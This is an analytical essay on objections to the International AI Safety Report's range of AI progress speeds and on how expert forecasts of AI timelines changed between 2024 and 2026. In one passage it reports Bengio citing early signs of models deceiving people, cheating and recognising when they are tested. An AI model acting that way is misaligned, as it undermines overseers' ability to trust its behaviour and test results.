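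The paper shouldn't be read as the private opinion of the report's contributors as a whole. Seven of its 22 authors had been Chair, scientific lead, senior adviser or writer for at least one edition of the report, but Clare, Prunkl, Narayanan and Kapoor did not sign it.

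## The objections that the range was too alarmist or too noncommittal

A limited search found no published argument that the reports' sentences about slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress were wrong or useless. The search didn't cover the think tanks and safety campaigns most likely to complain. People have objected to the reports' tone, to gaps in their coverage and to who took part.

Two complaints about the series come close to these objections. One is that it makes the future sound too frightening, and the other is that it doesn't commit to anything.

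### Seoighe's objection to the tone

In a note at the back of the Interim Report, Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel, formally objected that its general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as open, but thought the language could still suggest that the outlook was bleak "no matter what steps are taken". That could weaken the report's effect on policymakers.

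Seoighe seems to have worried that an alarmist report would discourage officials from acting, since an official who believes that things will go badly whatever she does has little reason to pay for safety research. People who call a report alarmist more often fear that it will lead to too much regulation.

He was objecting to tone, and neither of his two notes mentions the statements on pace. Those statements are not especially bleak, since they include slow progress, and fast progress could bring new medicines sooner as well as new weapons. Eight months later, he described the pace of AI much as the reports do. He told Silicon Republic that some people thought humans could lose control of AI fairly soon and others thought it was decades away, and that much of the disagreement was about how far and how quickly the risks would develop. He also said that exponential growth at the current rate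 would have to stop because it would soon need more power than the planet can generate, though new disruptors could keep appearing.

The best reply to Seoighe's note is that the writers' job was to look for risks. Bengio and his colleagues state at the start of the Interim Report that they don't try to assess all of AI's possible effects, including its benefits. Seoighe himself defended the 2025 Report this way, saying that its purpose was to ask what could go wrong. The highlights of the Interim Report also begin with the good that AI could do if people govern it properly, and end by saying that nothing about AI's future is inevitable.

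This only partly answers Seoighe. A report on risks has to list them, but it can also say which ones could be fixed soon. The Interim Report's highlights say that there are various methods for reducing the risks, then immediately add that they all have limitations. The conclusion says that no existing method gives a quantitative guarantee of safety. Both statements may be accurate, but a reader who sees them after a list of dangers could easily get the impression he feared.

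No other panel member published a note like his. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the chief scientist of CSIRO, the Australian research agency that supplied the country's panel member, called the Interim Report "brave and insightful". (One can, of course, find a text brave and also too gloomy.)

In his second note, Seoighe asked that future editions discuss how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the way people get information. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. According to Seoighe, the team dealt with Ireland's human rights objections in later versions, and Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin, joined the writing group.

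The 2026 Report then moved somewhat in the other direction. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to frontier risks and left wider concerns, including human rights and fairness, mainly to other assessments, such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. The narrower scope may make it harder to lighten the tone, because frontier risks include some of the most dramatic AI risks. However, the executive summary prominently states that AI can bring significant benefits.

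### Whether naming extremely rapid progress makes it seem likelier

A critic who thought the range itself alarmist could argue that a government-commissioned report gives extremely rapid progress credibility it hasn't earned. The critic could cite the statement in the Interim Report and the 2025 Report that experts "variously support" three speeds, or the statement in the 2026 Report that progress could "accelerate dramatically". The objection would be that such wording puts a view only a few people hold beside a common one without distinguishing them.

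Gaël Varoquaux, one of the senior advisers, has supplied some material for this argument without making it himself. In *AI*, the slides for a talk on technology and public policy, Varoquaux (2025) called AI a "gradual evolution in technology" and a long-term revolution in everyday life. He pointed out that productivity gains in past industrial revolutions became visible only about 20 years after an invention. To illustrate inflated promises, he linked to a 2016 news story about a self-driving system planned for 2019 and a later one in which experts thought fully self-driving cars were unlikely before 2035.

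Varoquaux also thought there was a bubble in AI, citing the $22 billion that investors put into generative AI start-ups in 2023. He quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. If this applies to forecasts, a reader should be wary when people whose companies need investors predict very fast progress. But that isn't a reason to leave their prediction out, since people can have a financial interest in a true claim.

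He was criticising hype in general. He listed the International AI Safety Report among the collaborative reports behind his talk, and he did not criticise its statements on pace in the slides. His own view also falls towards the slow end of the range.

A critic of the pace statements could find better support in the Interim Report's conclusion. The Interim Report says there that AI will probably affect many parts of life profoundly and that progress "might continue to be rapid", and it infers from this, by the precautionary principle, an urgent need to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. This argument doesn't consider a slowdown, although the highlights say some experts think a slowdown is by far the most likely outcome. But the conclusion mentions only rapid progress, not extremely rapid progress. It also asks for fairly little, since someone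 who expects a slowdown could still agree that governments should spend more on understanding AI.

The publicity for the 2026 Report emphasises rapid progress more than the Report itself does. In the launch announcement on PR Newswire, Bengio's office listed six highlights, starting with the rapid improvement in AI capabilities. None of them mentions that progress could slow or plateau by 2030. The announcement also says that AI can complete some programming tasks that take a person "multiple hours", while the Report's list of key developments says that AI can "reliably" complete some that take about half an hour. The two figures are compatible because they assume different success rates, but the announcement gives only the longer one and doesn't include the word "reliably".

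Bengio has replied to the broader charge of alarmism. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", but that researchers had since seen early signs of models deceiving people, cheating and recognising when they were being tested. He also cited a cyberattack in late 2025 in which attackers allegedly backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

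This is a good answer to someone who thinks the risks are imaginary, but less so to someone who doubts that progress will be extremely rapid, because a model's cheating on a test is little evidence of how quickly the next model will improve. The International AI Safety Report has a better defence on pace, because it gives a reason for a possible acceleration, which is that AI might speed up AI research. A sceptic can judge the evidence for that. Leaving the possibility out would also have been a judgement about its probability, but one that readers couldn't see.

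### The missing United States nominee

The list of countries that nominated panel members in 2026 doesn't include the United States. The reported facts don't establish that it is absent because its government thought the series had become too alarmist.

When the 2026 Report came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. Press coverage left it unclear whether the US government disliked the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the earlier nominee, did not respond to a request for comment.

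A year earlier, US Vice President J.D. Vance had told the Paris summit that restricting AI development would paralyse a very promising technology. In *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Ali (2025) described the speech as a sign that US policy was moving from safety to opportunity. Sayash Kapoor, who wrote part of the 2025 Report, told Ali that Vance was partly pushing back against the idea that making AI safer requires shutting it down.

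Kapoor had some sympathy with that complaint. He thought that over the previous two years the debate had shifted drastically from evidence-based safety to speculation and existential risk. But he exempted the 2025 Report, which he regarded as an important evidence-based overview. He also warned that companies would take more risks with their products if governments openly disavowed safety.

None of these accounts connects the US decision with the range of speeds. Vance predicted "countless, revolutionary applications" in medicine, national security and other fields, so if his speech helps explain the decision, the objection was probably not that the report overestimated AI. A government can expect AI to advance very quickly and still not want to be associated with a report on its dangers.

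### Whether the range tells governments anything

The opposite objection would be that a range from slow to extremely rapid progress rules out almost nothing. It could also hide where most experts stand, or give a small minority's view as much space as everyone else's. The sentences most open to this objection are those listing three speeds in the Interim Report and the 2025 Report, and the one about 2030 in the 2026 Report.

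The limited search found no researcher or safety advocate who had published this objection either, but several readers noticed the lack of a conclusion. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, by the British technology industry's trade association, techUK, described the Interim Report as an overview of current understanding "rather than confident or conclusive views" and attributed this to the lack of scientific consensus. It did not present this as a criticism, and elsewhere called the analysis nuanced.

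News outlets focused on the disagreement. Computer Weekly emphasised that experts disagreed about what AI could already do and how it might develop. CTV News ran the headline *No expert consensus on AI risks, trajectory 'remarkably uncertain'*, quoting the Interim Report's conclusion, where the phrase covers good and bad outcomes as well as speed. The story began by saying it was unclear whether AI would help or harm us. That is vaguer than the Interim Report, which says that AI is already causing harm through deepfakes, scams and biased outputs. Uncertainty about the future may have made the findings about the present sound less certain too, though one news story is very little evidence.

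Kapoor gave the best reply, telling Ali that "even laying out where experts disagree is quite helpful", because those are often the areas that need more research. He also valued the agreement that people with "wildly different opinions" had reached on the risks. His defence carries some weight because he has his own position on pace. He and Narayanan have argued elsewhere that AI will take decades to transform the economy, so he could have complained that the range gave too much room to people who disagree with him.

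This reply works well for research funders. If experts disagree about whether AI will speed up AI research, a funder can pay for studies that measure the effect. It is less helpful to a finance minister who has to settle a budget by March, because she can't wait for the studies and still doesn't know which outcome is likelier.

Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers of the 2026 Report, gave a similar answer to China Daily. He said that policymakers, whatever their position on policy, should prioritize understanding a "potentially quite wild situation" better. A government could do that however fast AI progressed within the range. But it would still have to decide how much to spend on it, which depends on how likely the wild outcomes are.

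The 2026 Report says it aims to help policymakers with an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The range at least shows policymakers that either mistake is possible, though not which one they are more likely to make.

Adding the number of experts who hold each view would help, but someone would first have to decide who counts as an expert. Chinasa Okolo, a member of the writing group for the Interim Report, raised a related concern in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024). She repeated the three speeds without objecting to them, but argued that governments, researchers and civil society groups from the Global South needed a larger role. She noted that most frontier AI research takes place in Western countries and China. A count of only frontier researchers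 would therefore have left out most of the world. Okolo doesn't apply her point to forecasts, but anyone who wants the reports to say what "most experts" think would have to address it.

### Whether a list without probabilities is neutral

Both complaints depend partly on whether a list of possibilities can be neutral. The report assigns no probabilities to them, but readers may assign their own, as Schneider warned in the dispute over climate scenarios.

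A reader who knew nothing else about AI and gave every listed possibility the same chance would get different probabilities from two parts of the 2026 Report. The executive summary lists three possibilities and counts slowing down and reaching a plateau as one, so she would give that outcome 33% and acceleration 33%. Section 1.3 lists four scenarios because it separates a stall from a slowdown, so she would give those two a combined 50% and acceleration 25%. Her estimates would change only because the two passages divide the possibilities differently.

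Few policymakers would do this so mechanically. But a possibility probably gains some weight from being on an official list, and more if it takes up two items. The writers can't avoid this by leaving out the probabilities, because they still have to choose the items. This gives some support to the first complaint, that naming extremely rapid progress makes it seem more likely. It also supports the second, since readers will form some estimate of the odds anyway, and the writers could have given them a better one.

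The averages from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel were 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. Read loosely, they suggest that a reader who gave each outcome a one-third chance would be about 10 percentage points too high on rapid progress and 16 too low on moderate, which is a tolerable error for most decisions.

The complaint about unearned standing is weak when applied to rapid progress in general, but stronger for extreme acceleration, such as six years' worth of progress in two. The median superforecaster in the institute's pilot study gave that an 8% chance, so a reader who assumed a one-in-three chance would be about four times too high by that standard. The gap would be smaller if the forecasters were too cautious.

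### Vague words and false precision

The other question is whether a wrong or misleading number would do more harm than a vague sentence. Defenders of the range can argue that it would, because people repeat numbers without their conditions, although people also drop the qualifications from verbal statements.

techUK's summary of the Interim Report made both groups of experts sound less certain than the report did. The Interim Report says some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely", which became "most likely" in the summary. It says others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely", which became "possible". techUK also took the discussion of scaling as showing the importance of continued investment in computing infrastructure. The Interim Report does not recommend this investment, and it says experts disagree about whether scaling will be enough.

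BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* made a similar mistake in 2026. It correctly reported all three possibilities for 2030 and their causes, but said that the writers "anticipate" continued improvement. The executive summary says only that current trends are "consistent with" continued improvement, which is not a forecast. Readers are less likely to catch this mistake than a wrong percentage, because few would think to check a verb against the original.

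Giving numerical probabilities also has risks. If the Interim Report had given a slowdown a 70% chance, a minister might have cut the budget for monitoring AI companies. Seven months after the report, OpenAI announced o3's test results. These wouldn't have proved the forecast wrong, because it left a 30% chance of no slowdown, but the minister might have thought they did and trusted the next report less. A vague range would have avoided that embarrassment, but the minister couldn't have used it to decide whether to cut the budget.

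Researchers could test which problem is worse. They could give several hundred officials the 2026 Report's sentence about 2030, and give half of them the available forecasts too, including how widely the forecasters disagreed. A week later, they could ask all the officials what experts expect and how they would divide a fixed budget among several preparations. If those who saw the forecasts remembered a single figure and spent the whole budget preparing for one outcome, the writers would have good reason to keep forecasts out of their summary. If those who saw only the sentence had very different ideas of what experts expect, its vagueness would be the worse problem.

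## How expert views moved between 2024 and 2026

The 2026 Report added a plateau to the possible speeds of AI progress. The range statements describe which speeds are possible, not how many experts expect each one, so the addition alone does not show that experts had become more doubtful about AI since 2024. In a long-running survey of AI researchers, the forecast date for AI that outperforms people at everything moved five years earlier. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a much-quoted date for a weaker kind of AI moved later.

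### What a change of wording can show

The range statements don't specify how many experts hold each view. The "some experts" who expect a slowdown could be 60% of the field in one edition and 20% in the next, and the phrase would be accurate both times. The people choosing the words also changed as the writing group grew and new lead writers took over, and Bengio narrowed the scope. In 2026 the writers also had the OECD's scenarios to work from, including one in which progress stalls, and that may be the whole reason the word "plateau" is in the summary.

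The wording shows which possibilities the writers thought policymakers should hear about. They gave more prominence to AI speeding up AI research with each edition, so they evidently thought it deserved more attention. They may also have thought it more probable, but the text doesn't show whether they did. A doctor might add a rare disease to a checklist because a cheap test for it has become available, without thinking the disease has become more common.

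To find out whether opinion changed, we need sources that put the same question to similar people more than once.

### Researchers' dates moved earlier

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked people who have published at leading AI venues when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) received answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined answers gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2027 and 50% by 2047, assuming that nothing disrupts science.

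AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024, and the 50% year was 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. It had been 2061 in the 2016 survey and about 2060 in the 2022 survey. The biggest shift, from about 2060 to 2047, came before the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the estimate moved another five years earlier during the period of the reports. With that last change, the expected wait from the survey date fell from 24 years to 18.

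The December 2024 answers date from the month the 2025 Report stopped adding evidence. AI Impacts didn't publish them until September 2026, so neither full edition could have used them. OpenAI also announced o3's test results in December 2024, and some researchers may have answered before hearing about those results.

The survey has a low response rate. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from. Other people choose not to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society. He declined the 2023 survey because he thought many of the questions took the viewpoint of people worried about existential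 risk, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

If the researchers who refuse to answer the survey tend to expect slower progress, 2042 is too early as an estimate of what researchers in the field think. The five-year change is more reliable than the date, as long as the same sorts of people refuse each time.

### Forecasters who changed direction

Surveys taken a year or more apart can miss large shifts in opinion between them. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes its members' timeline forecasts more often. Its best-known members are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, who both worked on the scenario *AI 2027*. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing it.

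Both men then moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that attributes the second move to rapid progress at Anthropic. Between the two moves, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to news articles about the later dates with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which aimed to correct common misunderstandings.

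The AI Futures Project most regularly updates its forecasts for the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. By August, their timelines had shortened only slightly, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

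The 2026 Report drew on evidence from before December 2025, so its writers finished when the forecast dates were near the late end of their range. If they had printed Kokotajlo's median, it would have differed from his updated one by more than a year within a few months. That is a practical reason to put such numbers in a Key Update, though these forecasts come from two people who follow the subject unusually closely. FutureSearch notes that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and those who do generally don't update them.

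### Why Metaculus's date moved later

Metaculus combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up and takes part. A user called Anthony posted its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020, and it has been open since. The rules, which also appear on the site under an older title, *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, require a single system that can do several specified tasks. Its developers can either demonstrate that it can do them or make a credible statement that it can. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote on it.

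The last row of the table comes from Metaculus's own list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| When | Median date | Time from then to the median | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | about 32 months | 1,523 |
| July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | about 22 months | 1,663 |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | about 24 months | about 1,700 |
| July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | about 25 months | about 1,800 |

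The forecast date moved earlier in the first half of 2025 and then later by nearly 16 months. A date like this tends to move later just because time passes without the event happening, so the later shift is not by itself evidence that these forecasters had lost confidence in AI progress.

The July 2025 Metaculus forecast shows how large that effect can be. It put the chance of weakly general AI at 25% by 28 December 2025, 50% by 2 May 2027 and 75% by 9 May 2030. If we assume that the probability is spread evenly between those dates, about 36% of it lay before 26 July 2026. The question was still open on that date, so only the remaining 64% still counted. The new median is the date by which half of that 64% has also passed, which is when the original forecast reaches 68%, in the first half of 2029. So if the forecasters had learned only that the event hadn't happened yet, their median should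 have moved to 2029, but it moved only to August 2028.

By this estimate, that year's news made forecasters slightly more optimistic about the speed of progress, even though their predicted date moved later. The exact number of months deserves little weight, because the even spread is a rough assumption and the forecasters aren't all the same people. The rules also date the event from the first public description of the winning system, so judges could still decide that an older system qualifies.

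Metaculus has a harder question about the "first general AI system", and its median date has hardly moved since February 2025. It was July 2032 then, September 2032 in March 2026, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, and October 2032 in July 2026. An essay copied on Longterm Wiki, written after GPT-4o's release in 2024, gives mid-2030, so this date too seems to have moved later at some point. To qualify, a system must pass a demanding Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and have the robotic skills to assemble a detailed model car. A forecaster could therefore be very impressed by the chatbots of 2026 and still expect no system to meet the robotics requirement until 2032.

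*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, covered five types of expert and found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time until AGI in recent years. That is a fair summary of the longer trend. On Metaculus, however, the estimated time remaining has shrunk since early 2025, but the forecast date has not moved earlier.

### Why the dates are so far apart

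The latest medians run from 2028 for the Automated Coder to 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later medians for AGI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute ran the survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Both of those years are conditional on more than half of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute first asked for the probability of this, and the median answer was 80% for both groups. It then asked when it would happen, if it does. The experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

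Multiplying by 0.8 removes the condition, though only approximately, because the two medians may come from different people. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 40%, and it reaches 50% only around 2057. Readers who took a headline such as "Experts expect AGI by 2050" to mean that AGI is as likely as not by then would be about seven years too early.

Under this definition, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as that professional. A footnote in the same post describes AGI differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but the institute says it gave the panel the longer version.

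Even so, this milestone is easier in one respect than high-level machine intelligence, which includes physical tasks, yet its date is later. This may be partly because most panelists must agree, and people could keep arguing for years after a system met the criteria. The difference is probably also due to who answered, since AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, while most of the institute's panel are economists, policy specialists and others outside AI research.

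Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts also asks when machines could take over every occupation. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the December 2024 survey. The 2098 date is 56 years after the one for high-level machine intelligence. The gap makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, and machines that were better and cheaper at every task could do every job. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the similar gap in the 2023 survey as an example of how framing affects answers.

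Both dates moved in the same direction, though, one by five years and the other by 18. The survey is therefore unreliable for predicting a particular year, but more useful for judging whether researchers were becoming more or less bullish.

Some researchers think AGI is already here under a looser definition. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. The sample is small and may not be typical.

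In the same survey, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said that AGI exists or will within five years, at least 18% must have said both. Some of the researchers surveyed evidently expect the breakthrough soon or think it has already happened, whereas the sceptics in the reports tend to treat the need for one as a reason to expect slow progress.

### Whether experts came to agree

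The median expert opinion can move while experts disagree as much as before. The International AI Safety Report says that experts disagree, so changes in the spread of opinion are at least as relevant to that claim as changes in the median.

The band of uncertainty around the combined forecast in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was narrower than in 2022, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* attributes to the larger sample. The band shows how precisely the survey measures the average, rather than how much respondents agree. About four times as many people answered in 2023, which would roughly halve the band's width even if they disagreed as much as before. In a post on the results, AI Impacts says that individuals "disagreed a lot".

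The combined year can also hide disagreement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each researcher gives three pairs of years and probabilities, and that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose they combine them by averaging, and three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 35%. The average is 55%, so the combined forecast passes 50% before 2040, although two of the three think it will probably take longer. If only the first researcher became more confident, the combined year would still move earlier.

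The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence on this because it asked the same people the same question twice, in summer 2025 and spring 2026. It asked how much AI will have affected society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards, 8 to electricity and 9 to agriculture. A total of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

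Most people barely changed their forecasts. Over the same nine months of AI news, about 74% stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point.

The gap between the two groups' averages shrank from 0.36 to 0.17. The share of experts who thought AI's most likely impact was on the level of electricity also rose, from 38% to 53%. This suggests some convergence on the size of AI's eventual impact, but someone can be sure that AI will matter as much as electricity without knowing whether that will take five years or fifteen. The institute's AGI date can't show whether views on timing converged, because it comes from a single survey with no earlier one to compare it with. The middle half of the forecasts runs from 2039 to 2065, which is a wide range given that the respondents had already assumed AGI will arrive.

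On Metaculus, the spread of forecast dates for weakly general AI narrowed in the first half of 2025. The 25% date stayed at December 2025, while the 75% date moved from March 2032 to May 2030. Forecasters had given up some of their slowest scenarios, but the median alone doesn't show this because it moved by less than six months.

In its August update, the AI Futures Project also distinguished its dates from its confidence in them. It changed the dates very little but said it was somewhat more confident in them. A reply in a discussion on the project's site explains why the two may be linked. If evidence pointed to a later date for the Automated Coder, the forecasters might become less certain of that date, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

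### Whether the experts are too slow

When the Forecasting Research Institute published its expert panel's forecasts on AI research and development, it said that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

In the spring 2026 survey, for example, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time on METR's test by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model that managed 3.1 hours. Most of the expected gain had therefore happened with more than seven months of the year left.

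The forecast for 2026 wasn't unreasonable. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the trend the 2026 Report quotes. The median expert's forecast that AI would manage eight-hour tasks in 2030 is more surprising. If that means mid-2030, the doubling time after 2026 would have to lengthen from seven months to nearly three years. Superforecasters said 2028, which also implies a slowdown, but a much milder one. If the seven-month doubling continued from METR's May figure, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027.

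Experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as shortages of data or money. But their forecasts require it to begin almost at once, and the Anthropic result came well before they predicted. This is one result on one kind of task, and AI has improved most quickly at software, so it doesn't follow that a forecast of 2050 for AGI is too late by a similar factor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that expert forecasts of AGI have no track record yet.

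The institute's finding affects how to read the 2026 Report, which quotes the same panel on mathematics and electricity use. If the panel tends to underestimate progress on benchmarks, its median forecast for FrontierMath was probably too low, and a policymaker who took that figure as the middle of the plausible range would have planned for less progress than was likely.
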